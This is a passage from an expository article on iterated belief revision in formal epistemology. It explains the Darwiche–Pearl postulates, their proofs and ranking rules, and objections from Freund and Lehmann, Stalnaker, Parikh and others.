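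Even where the method succeeds, it measures the ranks an agent already has and does not determine how firmly the agent should accept its next piece of news. Spohn leaves that question outside the theory. On his view, the update describes how the rest of a belief state should adjust once experience has changed the agent's attitude to A, and that initial change is not open to rational assessment. AGM has a similar gap. As Almeida and Casals point out, it offers little guidance on how to obtain the preferences it requires. Ranking theory needs more outside information than AGM, because it uses the distances between worlds as well as their order.

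## The four Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Ranking theory gives an agent an exact rule for each revision, provided the agent can say how firmly it accepts the new sentence. Darwiche and Pearl looked for less demanding conditions, stated without numbers, that any reasonable rule for repeated revision should meet. The four postulates in their 1997 paper limit how learning one sentence may affect the agent's conditional beliefs.

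Each postulate compares what an agent believes after learning A and then B with what it would have believed after learning B alone. Bel(Ψ) is the belief set of the belief state Ψ.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B ⊢ A, then Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B) | If B implies A, learning A first makes no difference. |
| C2 | If B ⊢ ¬A, then Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B) | If B contradicts A, learning A first makes no difference. |
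| C3 | If A ∈ Bel(Ψ∗B), then A ∈ Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) | If B alone would have made the agent believe A, it still believes A after learning A and then B. |
| C4 | If ¬A ∉ Bel(Ψ∗B), then ¬A ∉ Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) | If B alone would not have made the agent disbelieve A, learning A and then B does not do so either. |

By the Ramsey test, Bel(Ψ∗B) contains X exactly when the agent has the conditional belief B ⇒ X. So each postulate also limits how conditional beliefs can change when the agent learns A. Under C1 and C2, the agent neither gains nor loses any conditional belief whose antecedent implies A or implies ¬A. Under C3, the agent never loses a conditional belief of the form B ⇒ A, and under C4, it never gains one of the form B ⇒ ¬A.

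### What AGM allows without them

Suppose someone has lost their keys, which must be in the hall, on the desk, in the car or at the office. They think the hall most likely, then the desk, then the car, then the office. They search the hall and find nothing. AGM requires them to believe now that the keys are on the desk, but it does not fix the order of the other places, so it permits this change:

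| Where the keys are | Before | After "not in the hall" |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | first | second |
| Desk | second | first |
| Car | third | third |
| Office | fourth | second |

If they then learn that the keys are not on the desk either, they will look at the office. If they had learned at the start that the keys were in neither place, they would have looked in the car. Learning that the keys are not in the hall gives them no reason to prefer the office to the car. C1 forbids this switch from the car to the office, because "in the car or at the office" implies "not in the hall".

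Darwiche and Pearl's own case against AGM that bears on C2 concerns a lady who sounds smart and looks rich. We believe that she is both. We also think the two qualities unconnected, so we would still believe that she was rich if she turned out not to be smart. We then hear that she is not smart, and we go on believing that she is rich. Finally we find out that this evidence was wrong and that she is smart after all. None of this has anything to do with her money. Yet AGM allows the following change when we hear that she is not smart:

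| The lady is | Before | After "not smart" |
|---|---|---|
| Smart and rich | first | third |
| Smart, not rich | second | second |
| Not smart, rich | second | first |
| Neither | third | second |

When we hear that she is smart after all, we choose between the top two rows of the table and conclude that she is poor. C2 rules this out. Since "smart" contradicts the earlier false report that she was not smart, we should end up with the beliefs we would have had without that report.

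In another of their examples, an animal in the distance seems to be barking like a dog, so we conclude that it is not a bird and does not fly. If it turned out to be a bird, we would change our minds and believe that it flies. On a closer look we see it fly. It would be odd if seeing it fly cost us the conditional belief that it flies if it is a bird, but AGM permits that as well:

| The animal is | Before | After "it flies" |
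|---|---|---|
| A non-bird that does not fly | first | second |
| A non-bird that flies | second | first |
| A bird that flies | third | third |
| A bird that does not fly | fourth | third |

If we now learn that the animal is a bird, the two kinds of bird are equally plausible, and we no longer believe that it flies, although we saw it fly. C3 excludes this case because learning "it is a bird" would have made us believe "it flies" before we saw the animal fly, so it must still do so afterwards.

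The example of the lady also illustrates C4. Suppose that we still believe she is smart and rich, with "smart, not rich" and "not smart, rich" tied for second place, and that a friend tells us again that she is smart. AGM requires only that "smart and rich" stay on top, so it allows "smart, not rich" to fall behind "not smart, rich". If we then learn that she does not have both qualities, we conclude that she is not smart. We believe this only because the friend told us that she is smart, since without that remark we would have had no view about which quality she lacked. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer 2011) sums up C4 as the principle that no input can act as its own defeater.

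In each of the four cases the agent obeys every AGM postulate and breaks just one of C1 to C4, so none of C1 to C4 follows from AGM together with the other three. A computer-checked formalisation of the 1997 paper, *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, shows the same with four small numerical revisions. The keys example and both stories about the lady use numbers from that formalisation.

### The matching conditions on plausibility orders

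Every belief state that obeys AGM has a plausibility order, and each postulate corresponds to a condition on how that order may change when the agent learns A.

| Postulate | When the agent learns A |
|---|---|
| C1 | The order among the A-worlds stays the same. |
| C2 | The order among the ¬A-worlds stays the same. |
| C3 | An A-world that was strictly more plausible than a ¬A-world is still strictly more plausible. |
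| C4 | An A-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬A-world is still at least as plausible. |

Darwiche and Pearl proved that a revision rule that obeys the AGM postulates satisfies each of C1 to C4 exactly when it meets the corresponding condition. The proof for C2 shows the method. It relies on the representation theorem, by which an agent who learns a sentence allows exactly the most plausible worlds in which that sentence is true.

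First, suppose that the order among the ¬A-worlds stays the same, and let B be a sentence that implies ¬A.

1. Every B-world is a ¬A-world, so learning A does not change the order among the B-worlds.
2. The most plausible B-worlds are therefore the same in Ψ and in Ψ∗A.
3. So Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B), as C2 requires.

For the other direction, suppose that C2 holds, and let w and v be any two ¬A-worlds.

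1. In a finite language there is a sentence B that is true at w and v and nowhere else. Since both are ¬A-worlds, B implies ¬A.
2. By C2, Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B), so the two revisions allow the same worlds.
3. Revising Ψ by B allows w exactly when w is at least as plausible as v in the order of Ψ.
4. Revising Ψ∗A by B allows w exactly when w is at least as plausible as v in the order of Ψ∗A.
5. So w is at least as plausible as v before the agent learns A exactly when it is so afterwards.

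The two worlds were arbitrary, so the whole order among the ¬A-worlds stays the same.

The proof for C1 is identical, with A-worlds in place of ¬A-worlds. For C3 and C4, suppose B is true only at an A-world w and a ¬A-world v. Learning B makes the agent believe A exactly when w is strictly more plausible than v, and it does not make the agent believe ¬A exactly when w is at least as plausible as v. The two conditions then follow from C3 and C4. For the converse of C3, suppose that learning B would make the agent believe A. Then the most plausible B-worlds are all A-worlds, and each is strictly more plausible than every ¬A-world where B is true. Learning A preserves this ordering, so no ¬A-world can be among the most plausible B-worlds afterwards. The argument for C4 is similar.

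Together, the conditions leave an agent only one way to change its order on learning A. It may move A-worlds up past ¬A-worlds, but it must keep the order within each group. C2 therefore removes the fault in the earlier example, where the red and non-red non-birds swapped places when an agent heard for a second time that an animal was a bird. The agent cannot change anything else in that example, because the birds were already ahead of the non-birds.

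The conditions also reduce the number of permitted orders. An agent that believes an animal is a red bird, and has no view about whether it sings, ranks six worlds below the most plausible ones. When it hears "bird" again, AGM allows it to rearrange those six in any of 4,683 ways. If they were tied beforehand, C1 keeps the two non-red-bird worlds tied with each other, C2 keeps the four non-bird worlds tied with each other, and C4 prevents the bird worlds from falling behind the non-bird worlds. The only two permitted outcomes are that all six worlds stay tied or that the two non-red-bird worlds move ahead of the four non-bird worlds.

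That remaining choice concerns conditionals whose antecedents leave A open, such as "if the animal is not a red bird". C3 and C4 have only a little to say about these. In combination, however, the postulates go further than they do separately. *A note on Darwiche and Pearl* derives from AGM, C1 and C3 that if B alone would make the agent believe A, then

Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B).

C3 by itself guarantees only that the agent goes on believing A. The proof has three steps:

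1. Since learning B would make the agent believe A, KM5 and KM6 imply that revising Ψ by B gives the same beliefs as revising it by A ∧ B.
2. By C3, revising Ψ∗A by B also makes the agent believe A, so this too gives the same beliefs as revising Ψ∗A by A ∧ B.
3. A ∧ B implies A, so by C1 revising Ψ by A ∧ B and revising Ψ∗A by A ∧ B give the same beliefs.

In the barking example, then, seeing the animal fly must not change anything we would believe on learning that it is a bird, including any beliefs about its feathers or eggs.

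### A rule that satisfies all four

Darwiche and Pearl showed that C1 to C4 are consistent with AGM by giving one ranking rule that satisfies them all. The rule lowers the rank of every A-world by κ(A) and raises the rank of every other world by 1.

Only the most plausible A-worlds end up at rank 0, so the new belief set is the one AGM requires. As with Spohn's update, C1 and C2 hold because all the A-worlds move by the same amount and so do all the ¬A-worlds. No A-world rises in rank, while every ¬A-world rises by 1, so an A-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬A-world becomes strictly more plausible. This is enough for both C3 and C4.

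Applied to the lady, with "smart and rich" at rank 0, each of the mixed cases at 1 and "neither" at 2, the rule gives these results:

| The lady is | Before | After "not smart" | After "smart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart and rich | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smart, not rich | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not smart, rich | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 2 |

We believe throughout that she is rich, and in this case the second report restores the original ranks exactly.

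In the computer-checked formalisation, Spohn's update satisfies C1 and C2 whatever the firmness. C3 and C4 hold only for the rule above, because Spohn's update can leave the agent believing the sentence it has just learned less firmly than before.

The rule is also stronger than the postulates require. It breaks every tie between an A-world and a ¬A-world in favour of the A-world, whereas C4 allows the tie to remain. So although the rule shows that the postulates are consistent, an agent can satisfy them without following it or having ranks at all.

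### The inconsistency in the 1994 version

Darwiche and Pearl first published the four postulates in 1994. That version kept the AGM framework, in which revision takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a belief set, so C2 required that if B ⊢ ¬A, then (K∗A)∗B = K∗B. Within months, Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann proved in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* that no revision rule can satisfy both this C2 and the AGM postulates.

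In their proof, ⊥ is a contradiction and ⊤ a tautology. Since ⊤ implies ¬⊥, C2 requires (K∗⊥)∗⊤ = K∗⊤. By Success, revising by ⊥ makes the agent believe every sentence, so K∗⊥ is the same for every K. Both sides of the equation are therefore the same for every K. But revising a consistent K by a tautology changes nothing, so K∗⊤ = K. It follows that all consistent belief sets are identical, which is absurd.

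Allowing revision only by consistent sentences, as Booth and Meyer do, does not save the 1994 version of C2, because the same difficulty arises with consistent sentences and three worlds c, d and e. Let K_c be the belief set of an agent that allows only c, and K_d that of an agent that allows only d. Let E be a sentence true only at e, and B a sentence true only at c and d.

1. By Success and Consistency, K_c∗E and K_d∗E both allow e and no other world, so K_c∗E = K_d∗E.
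2. B implies ¬E, so by C2, (K_c∗E)∗B = K_c∗B. B is true at c, so K_c already contains it, and by KM2, K_c∗B = K_c.
3. In the same way, (K_d∗E)∗B = K_d.
4. Since revision depends only on the belief set and the sentence, step 1 implies that (K_c∗E)∗B = (K_d∗E)∗B.
5. So K_c = K_d, although one allows only c and the other only d.

The first agent ranks c above d, and the second ranks d above c. C2 requires each agent to keep its ranking after learning E. But they then have the same belief set, so a rule that depends only on belief sets must give them the same ranking.

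Suppose two people are looking for the same keys. One is sure they are in the hall, the other that they are on the desk. Both hear that the keys are in the car, and both believe it. They then learn that this was wrong and that the keys are in the hall or on the desk. C2 requires each of them to return to their original belief, which they can do only if they remember something that their belief that the keys are in the car does not contain.

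The fault lies with C2 alone. Freund and Lehmann showed that C1, C3 and C4 are compatible with AGM even when revision depends only on the belief set. They kept that framework and weakened C2, so that it applies only when the agent already disbelieves B:

if ¬B ∈ K and B ⊢ ¬A, then (K∗A)∗B = K∗B.

This weaker postulate blocks step 2 of the proof, because K_c does not contain ¬B. Given the AGM postulates, it is equivalent to Freund and Lehmann's principle that any two agents who disbelieve a sentence respond to it in the same way. Formally, if ¬B belongs to both K and K′, then K∗B = K′∗B. Freund and Lehmann point out that anyone convinced by the case for C2 should accept this principle too, since it is the instance of C2 in which A is a contradiction.

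Intuitively, their principle describes an agent with fixed assumptions about what normally goes with what. When news contradicts its beliefs, the agent drops all those beliefs and adopts the news together with whatever normally accompanies it. Freund and Lehmann compare the agent to a physicist who revises a theory after an experiment but need not revise the methods physicists use to choose between theories. They concede that default assumptions must themselves come from evidence, but they hold that this happens over a longer time scale and leave it out of their theory.

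The search for the keys illustrates the drawback. After the mistaken report, both people disbelieve "in the hall or on the desk", so the principle requires them to respond to it in the same way. At least one of them therefore cannot return to their original view. Freund and Lehmann accept that their principle conflicts somewhat with the aim of retaining old beliefs, and they suggest that the AGM framework may be the wrong place to study repeated revision. Their theorem supports that suggestion at least as well as it supports their principle.

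### The move to belief states

Darwiche and Pearl chose the other solution, and in 1997 restated the postulates for belief states. In their version, agents who learn equivalent sentences are required to end up with the same belief set only if they start in the same belief state. Booth and Meyer attribute the change to Freund and Lehmann's criticism.

The proof on three worlds now fails at step 4. After learning E, the two agents have the same belief set but different belief states, because one still ranks c above d and the other d above c. When they learn B, the rule may therefore treat them differently. So C2 no longer contradicts AGM, and the ranking rule of the previous section, which revises ranking functions rather than belief sets, counts as a rule that satisfies both.

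The new version of KM4 requires that learning equivalent sentences in the same state produce the same belief set, but Booth and Meyer noticed that it does not require the same order. Suppose, in the example of the lady, that "smart, not rich" and "not smart, rich" are tied. An agent could leave them tied on hearing "she is smart", yet break the tie in favor of "smart, not rich" on hearing "it is not the case that she is not smart". Both responses satisfy C1 to C4 and leave the agent with the same factual beliefs. But if the agent then learned that she was not both smart and rich, it would believe that she was smart only if it had heard the second sentence. Booth and Meyer therefore require that learning equivalent sentences in the same state produce the same order. They suspect that Darwiche and Pearl intended this, and every well-known rule for repeated revision satisfies it.

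### Which postulate excludes forgetting

Under full meet revision, an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Jin and Thielscher proved that this operation satisfies C1, C3 and C4 but violates C2. They conclude that, of the four postulates, only C2 adds to AGM's protection of factual beliefs.

Full meet revision satisfies C1. Suppose B implies A, and an agent learns A and then B. If neither sentence contradicts what it believes at the time, it keeps all its old beliefs and adds B. Otherwise it is left with B alone. Learning B directly would have had the same result. Full meet revision violates C2 because an agent that learns A and then a sentence B that contradicts A always meets a contradiction, so it is left with B alone even if B was consistent with its original beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the lady is smart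 and rich, and then hears that she is not smart, believes only that she is not smart. If they then hear that she is smart after all, they believe only that she is smart. C2 would have restored their belief that she is rich.

Suppose an agent believes that an animal is a red bird that sings and nests nearby, and an expert then denies that it is a bird. If the expert later withdraws the denial and the agent learns that the animal is a bird, C2 guarantees that it regains all four beliefs. Until then, though, none of the four postulates guarantees that the agent still believes the animal is red. That depends on how it ranked red non-birds against non-red ones when it heard the expert, and the postulates allow an agent to learn "red" without changing that ranking.

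### Two recent applications

Researchers now use C1 to C4 as a standard test for theories of belief change outside the setting Darwiche and Pearl wrote them for. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, consider several agents with beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs. They represent all these beliefs in a single Kripke model, a network of possible worlds whose links show which worlds each agent considers possible. A revision makes one agent believe a new fact and does not change the others' beliefs about the facts.

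Thielscher and Son reformulate the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates for this setting. They prove that a generalised form of full meet revision satisfies all of the reformulated AGM postulates and all but one of the Darwiche–Pearl ones. They then construct a more sophisticated rule and discuss the obstacles to satisfying all the postulates. One difficulty is that the links show which worlds an agent considers possible but do not rank the worlds it has ruled out, and C1 to C4 constrain that ranking.

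*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) applies the theory to the training of neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Such a network's behaviour can be expressed as a collection of belief sets in propositional logic, and each training step changes one collection into the next. Aravanis shows that operations satisfying the Darwiche–Pearl postulates can model these changes. The operations are a revision rule that places every A-world above every ¬A-world and a corresponding rule for contraction.

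This result concerns how training can be described, and does not establish that training obeys C1 to C4. The postulates concern what an agent would believe after inputs it has not received, which cannot be inferred from a record of successive belief sets. Aravanis had earlier modelled the same kind of training by full meet revision, which violates C2. Both models fit the changes from one belief set to the next, but they add different plausibility orders.

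## Objections to the Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl meant their four postulates as conditions that every rational agent meets, so one convincing counterexample would refute a postulate. Jin and Thielscher report that almost everyone accepts C1, while opinions divide over C2. Under C2, an agent that learns A and then something that contradicts A must end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never learned A. This is reasonable if A was entirely mistaken, but A may also contain information that the later news does not affect.

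### The adder and the multiplier

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published the best-known counterexample in 2000. An agent knows nothing about an electric circuit that contains an adder and a multiplier. It learns that both are working, and then that the adder is not. It seems that the agent should still believe that the multiplier works, but C2 does not allow this:

1. "The adder is not working" contradicts "the adder and the multiplier are working".
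2. By C2, the agent must therefore end up with the beliefs it would have had on learning only that the adder is not working.
3. The agent began with no opinions, so by KM2 it would then have believed only that the adder is not working, and what follows from this.
4. So it has no view about the multiplier.

In an extreme example from Delgrande and Jin's *Parallel Belief Revision* (2012), an agent with no beliefs accepts a trillion unrelated claims as one long conjunction and then learns that one of them is false. C2 requires the agent to give up all the others.

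Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by arguing that revision treats its input as a single item, so an agent that rejects part of the item rejects all of it. If the agent had learned about the adder and the multiplier in two separate messages, it would have kept its belief about the multiplier. Whether C1 to C4 guarantee this depends on the order of the messages. If the agent hears about the multiplier first, C2 ensures that it keeps the belief, because the bad news contradicts only the second message, about the adder. If it hears about the adder first, the four postulates allow it to lose its belief about the multiplier, and Jin and Thielscher rely on their own Independence postulate to prevent this.

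The defence is plausible, but it depends on a distinction that cannot be drawn from logic alone. "Both are working" is equivalent to "the adder is working, and the multiplier is working if and only if the adder is". An agent that divides the message this second way and then rejects only the part about the adder will conclude that the multiplier is not working either. Hansson's Abe and Bob differed in the same way over Ms Smith's vote. If the number of items in a message matters, the input to a revision must include more than the logical content of a sentence.

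### Revising by several sentences at once

Delgrande and Jin add this information by letting an agent revise by a finite set of sentences, which they call parallel revision. Revising by the set {A, B} gives the agent the same factual beliefs as revising by the conjunction A ∧ B, but it may produce a different plausibility order, so the agent may respond differently to later news. In one of their examples, a reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob were both at a party, and you then learn that Alice was not. You should still believe that Bob was there if you know of no connection between them, but you may have reason to doubt it if they are a couple.

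Dongmo Zhang had already proposed a version of C2 for sets in 2004, under which an earlier set makes no difference if it contradicts a later one. Delgrande and Jin reject this because {adder works, multiplier works} contradicts {adder does not work}, so the agent would again forget the multiplier. They compare possible worlds by the members of the set S that are true in them:

if every member of S that is true at v is also true at w, then revising by S never improves v's position relative to w.

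So if w was more plausible than v before the revision, it stays more plausible, and if they were equally plausible, v cannot overtake w. Two worlds where the same members of S are true therefore keep their relative order. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, show that set versions of all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates follow from this principle. Under their version of C2, the earlier set makes no difference when the later news contradicts every member of it. The news about the adder contradicts only one, so the agent may keep its belief about the multiplier.

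Delgrande and Jin also want to require the agent to keep its belief that the multiplier works. They propose that if later news contradicts some members of the set, the agent must go on believing the others whenever they are logically consistent with the news. Chandler and Booth think this is too strong. Suppose the agent was convinced from the start that its friend Bill had connected the two components so that either both work or neither does. If it then learns that the adder is not working, it could reasonably give up its belief about the multiplier, even though "the multiplier works" does not logically contradict the news. Delgrande and Jin's remarks about couples support the same exception. They say that the other members should survive "insofar as possible", which Chandler and Booth note could mean as far as logic allows or as far as the agent's earlier beliefs about the evidence allow.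 Chandler and Booth find the claim convincing only on the second reading.

Chandler and Booth also give a method for constructing parallel revisions from ordinary ones. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Revise the initial order separately by each sentence in the set.
2. Merge the resulting orders. The most plausible worlds in each order together form the top level of the merged order. Remove them from all the orders, then form the next level in the same way, and so on.
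3. Revise the merged order by the conjunction of all the sentences, so that the agent believes every one of them.

In the circuit example, the agent starts with all four worlds tied.

| What works | After "adder works" | After "multiplier works" | Merged | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | first | first | first | first |
| Adder only | first | second | first | second |
| Multiplier only | second | first | first | second |
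| Neither | second | second | second | third |

When the agent learns that the adder is not working, it compares the last two rows and concludes that the multiplier works. If the agent believes that Bill linked the components, the result depends on the rule used in the first step. If that rule moves only the most plausible worlds to the top, "neither" ends up above the two mixed cases, and the agent concludes that both components have failed. If the rule moves every world where the new sentence is true above all the others, the agent still believes that the multiplier works.

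Chandler and Booth prove that their method satisfies Delgrande and Jin's principle for comparing worlds, and therefore C1 to C4 for sets. They also prove that it satisfies neither Zhang's version of C2 nor the requirement that the other members always survive. They have not yet worked out which further conditions would pick out exactly the revisions it produces. The method also does not determine how to divide a message into sentences, which the agent must do before revising.

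### Coins and witnesses

Robert Stalnaker objected to both C1 and C2. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn 2013) examines his clearer case, the one against C2. Two fair coins lie in closed boxes. Alice reports that the coin in box 1 landed heads, and Bert reports the same of the coin in box 2, so the agent believes both. Then Carla, who is more reliable than Alice, reports tails in box 1, and Dora, who is more reliable than Bert, reports tails in box 2. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports heads in box 1.

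The agent should now believe that box 1 contains heads and box 2 contains tails, since Elmer did not mention box 2 and Dora is more reliable than Bert. C2 gives a different result if the agent treats Carla's and Dora's reports as one sentence:

1. "Heads in box 1" contradicts "tails in both boxes".
2. By C2, the agent must therefore believe what it would have believed if it had heard Elmer immediately after Alice and Bert.
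3. At that point it already believed that box 1 contained heads, so by KM2 Elmer's report would have changed nothing.
4. So the agent must believe that both boxes contain heads.

This is worse than the circuit example, where the agent only lost a belief, because here it returns to a belief that a better witness has corrected. Stalnaker's diagnosis is that new information may conflict with an earlier message, yet "need not necessarily cast doubt on all of that information".

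Dividing the message helps in this case too. Suppose the agent initially thinks it less plausible that Alice and Bert are both wrong than that only one is. If the agent revises by the set {tails in box 1, tails in box 2} using Chandler and Booth's method with either of the rules just described, it ranks "both tails" as most plausible, the two mixed cases second and "both heads" last. Elmer's report then leads the agent to believe heads in box 1 and tails in box 2.

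One objection to C1 uses a message that reveals more than its content. Suppose a prize is in one of four urns, A, B, C or D. An agent firmly expects it to be in D and has no view about which of the other three is next most likely. A steward who knows where the prize is must point out an empty urn other than D, and he usually chooses B if he can. He points to C. The agent still expects the prize to be in D, but now thinks that if it is not there, it is in B, because if it were in A the steward would usually have pointed to B. The agent then learns that the prize is in A or B, and concludes that it is in B. Without the steward's hint, the agent would have had no view about which of the two held the prize. "In A or B" implies "not in C", so if the agent learned only "not in C" from the steward, it has violated C1.

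The natural reply is that the agent also learned that the steward pointed to C. If the language can express that fact and the agent revises by it, C1 no longer applies, because "in A or B" implies nothing about the steward.

Pacuit and colleagues answer Stalnaker's example against C2 in the same way. They first show that, in a model containing only the coins, the message "tails in both" leads the agent to rank "both heads" above each of the mixed cases, as if the two coins were connected, although nothing in the story suggests this. They then add to each state what the witnesses report about each box at each stage. The agent starts with a probability of one quarter for each arrangement of the coins and updates on the reports it receives. If it takes the reports to be independent and later witnesses to be more reliable, it ends up with a high probability for heads in box 1 and tails in box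 2. Different assumptions about the witnesses give different results. They also adapt the model to plausibility orders.

This answer protects C2 only by making it inapplicable to the sequence, since "Carla reports tails" and "Elmer reports heads" do not contradict each other. If the agent leaves open what each witness will say, AGM already determines the agent's later beliefs from its initial order. But that order must now rank combinations of facts and reports, and neither AGM nor C1 to C4 includes principles relating reports to facts. This supports Stalnaker's conclusion in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2008) that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing information about sources. Pacuit and colleagues accept that their models do not fully settle the matter. The theory has no rules for turning a story into sentences, so it is often unclear whether an example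 refutes a postulate or only misapplies it.

### Weaker versions of C2

Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, keep part of C2. Their starting point is Recovery, an AGM postulate for contraction, under which an agent that gives up A and then adds it again regains everything it lost. They ask what should happen in the opposite case, when an agent first accepts A and then takes it back. Their answer is that learning A should not change which ¬A-worlds are the most plausible. In terms of beliefs,

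Bel((Ψ∗A)∗¬A) = Bel(Ψ∗¬A).

The weaker postulate is the special case of C2 in which the later sentence is the negation of the earlier one. C2 preserves the order of all the ¬A-worlds, while the weaker postulate preserves only which of them are most plausible. Chopra and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to a group of principles about contraction. One consequence is that if an agent with no view about A accepts A and then gives it up, it returns to exactly its original beliefs.

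Chopra and colleagues support their weakening of C2 with an example. We believe that a man called George is an armed robber, and that if he is not, he has probably been convicted of illegal gun possession. A detective tells us that George has no criminal record. She then corrects herself, having found a file whose location shows that he has been convicted of either illegal gun possession or shoplifting, but not armed robbery. Under C2, we must conclude that the conviction was for gun possession. They think that the evidence does not justify this, and their condition allows us to leave the question open.

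A defender of C2 can reasonably reply that, before the detective said anything, we already thought gun possession was the most likely alternative to armed robbery. Her mistaken first statement about whether George had a record gives us no reason to change our view of which crime he would have committed, so if that view was reasonable, we should still hold it.

The weaker condition also fails to solve the two more serious counterexamples. In the circuit, all the worlds other than "both work" start out tied, so they are all among the most plausible worlds where "both work" is false, and the condition requires them to stay tied. The agent therefore still stops believing that the multiplier works when it learns that the adder does not. In Stalnaker's example, "both heads" is the most plausible world where "tails in both" is false. The condition requires it to remain so, and Elmer's report therefore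 again makes the agent believe that both coins landed heads.

Chopra and colleagues would exclude some such cases by assuming that all the information comes from one source. They adapt an example of Hansson's in which someone believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, hears that she had no children, and then hears that she did. If the same informant made both statements, the person no longer has a reason to give up the original beliefs and should return to them, but need not do so if the statements came from different informants. Chopra and colleagues also argue that when a sensor contradicts its previous reading, an agent should trust the new reading and discard all of the old one.

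Carla, Dora and Elmer are different people, so Stalnaker's example falls outside this assumption. But even with one source, the assumption does not always justify C2. Someone who says "Both are working. No, sorry, the adder isn't" has not withdrawn what they said about the multiplier.

### Parikh's relevance axiom

Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom, proposed in 1999, applies directly to these cases. Suppose a belief set can be divided into two sentences, C and D, that have no atomic sentences in common, and that the new information uses only atomic sentences from C. The axiom then requires the agent's beliefs about the subject of D to stay unchanged. If an agent believes that an animal is a bird and that it is raining in Uppsala, and learns that the animal is not a bird, the agent must still believe that it is raining in Uppsala. Full meet revision violates the axiom because the agent would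 lose the belief about the rain.

The relevance axiom supports the critics of C2. Once the agent has learned that the adder and the multiplier are working, its beliefs divide into one about the adder and one about the multiplier. The axiom therefore requires the agent to keep its belief about the multiplier when it gets the news about the adder, whereas C2 requires it to give that belief up. In Stalnaker's example, the axiom requires the agent to go on believing that box 2 contains tails, and C2 requires it to believe heads. So no agent that obeys AGM can satisfy both C2 and the relevance axiom.

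The axiom also conflicts with the other three postulates, but here it looks much less attractive. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining in Uppsala and, more firmly, that it is snowing in Lund. The agent learns that these beliefs are not both true, so it concludes that it is snowing in Lund and not raining in Uppsala. The agent then learns that it is not snowing in Lund.

1. The agent's beliefs now divide into one about Uppsala and one about Lund, and the latest news is only about Lund. By the relevance axiom, it must still believe that it is not raining in Uppsala.
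2. "No snow in Lund" implies "not both". By C1, the agent must therefore believe what it would have believed if it had learned only that there was no snow.
3. In that case, by the relevance axiom, it would have kept its original belief that it was raining in Uppsala.
4. So the agent must believe both that it is raining in Uppsala and that it is not.

The same reasoning gives a conflict with C3 and C4 if the agent first learns that exactly one of the reports is true, and then that there was no snow. If it had learned only that there was no snow, it would have kept its belief in the rain, and so believed that exactly one report was true. Under the relevance axiom, it ends up believing that neither is true, although it was told that one of them is.

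Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki (2008), in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, were the first to prove that the axiom is inconsistent with each of the four postulates, given AGM. Their proof used a language with three atomic sentences and one belief set. They note that moving from belief sets to belief states does not remove this inconsistency, although it did remove the one that Freund and Lehmann had found in C2.

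*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) extends the result to any finite language and any belief set that divides into unrelated parts. For C1, C3 and C4, the conflict arises in at least one belief state with each such belief set. For C2, it arises in every belief state with such a belief set. The conflict with C2 also arises whenever the agent has some beliefs but there are at least two atomic sentences about which it has none.

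Dalal's operator, which ranks worlds by how many atomic sentences separate them from the nearest world the agent considers possible, satisfies the relevance axiom, so by these results it violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The same is true of the parametrised difference operators, which generalise it. Independence implies C3 and C4, so it is incompatible with the relevance axiom, as is Spohn's update when used for revision. Peppas and colleagues add to this list the Conjunction postulate of Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas, which says that learning two compatible sentences in turn has the same effect as learning their conjunction.

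Aravanis and colleagues do not say which side should give way, but suggest either weakening the principles or looking for an entirely new approach. The examples suggest that the answer depends on the case. In the coin example, the relevance axiom gives the right result and C2 the wrong one, because the agent learned two unconnected facts and Elmer contradicted only one of them. In the weather example, C1 gives the right result. The agent gave up its belief in the rain only because it had heard that the reports were not both true and was more confident of the snow. Once it learns that there is no snow, it has no reason left to deny the rain.

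The belief set is the same in these cases. "Snow in Lund and no rain in Uppsala" divides into two parts whether the agent learned them separately or inferred one from the other. The relevance axiom should therefore apply only to beliefs that the agent treats as unconnected, which depends on its conditional beliefs as well as its factual ones. C2 should apply only to messages that the agent has reason to accept or reject as a whole. The objections mostly do not affect C3 and C4, and they matter for C1 only when the agent learns more from a message than the sentence it revises by.

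## Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision

C1 to C4 let an agent that learns A move A-worlds up past ¬A-worlds, but they leave open which ones and how far. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision settle this without assigning numbers to worlds. Each takes a plausibility order and a sentence A, and returns a new order with the most plausible A-worlds at the top, as AGM requires, so after a single revision the agent has the same factual beliefs under all three. The rules differ in how they rank the remaining worlds.

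Natural revision, which most authors credit to Boutilier, keeps the remaining worlds in their old order. Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak and colleagues, puts every A-world above every ¬A-world and keeps the old order within each group. Spohn rejected both rules in 1988, natural revision as too weak and lexicographic revision as too strong. Restrained revision, introduced by Booth and Meyer, keeps the remaining worlds in their old order but breaks ties between A-worlds and ¬A-worlds in favour of the A-worlds.

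Chandler and Booth (2019), in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity*, define the rules side by side. Write w ≤ v if w was at least as plausible as v before the revision, and w < v if it was strictly more plausible. For two worlds w and v that are not among the most plausible A-worlds:

| Rule | After revision by A, w is at least as plausible as v exactly when |
|---|---|
| Natural | w ≤ v |
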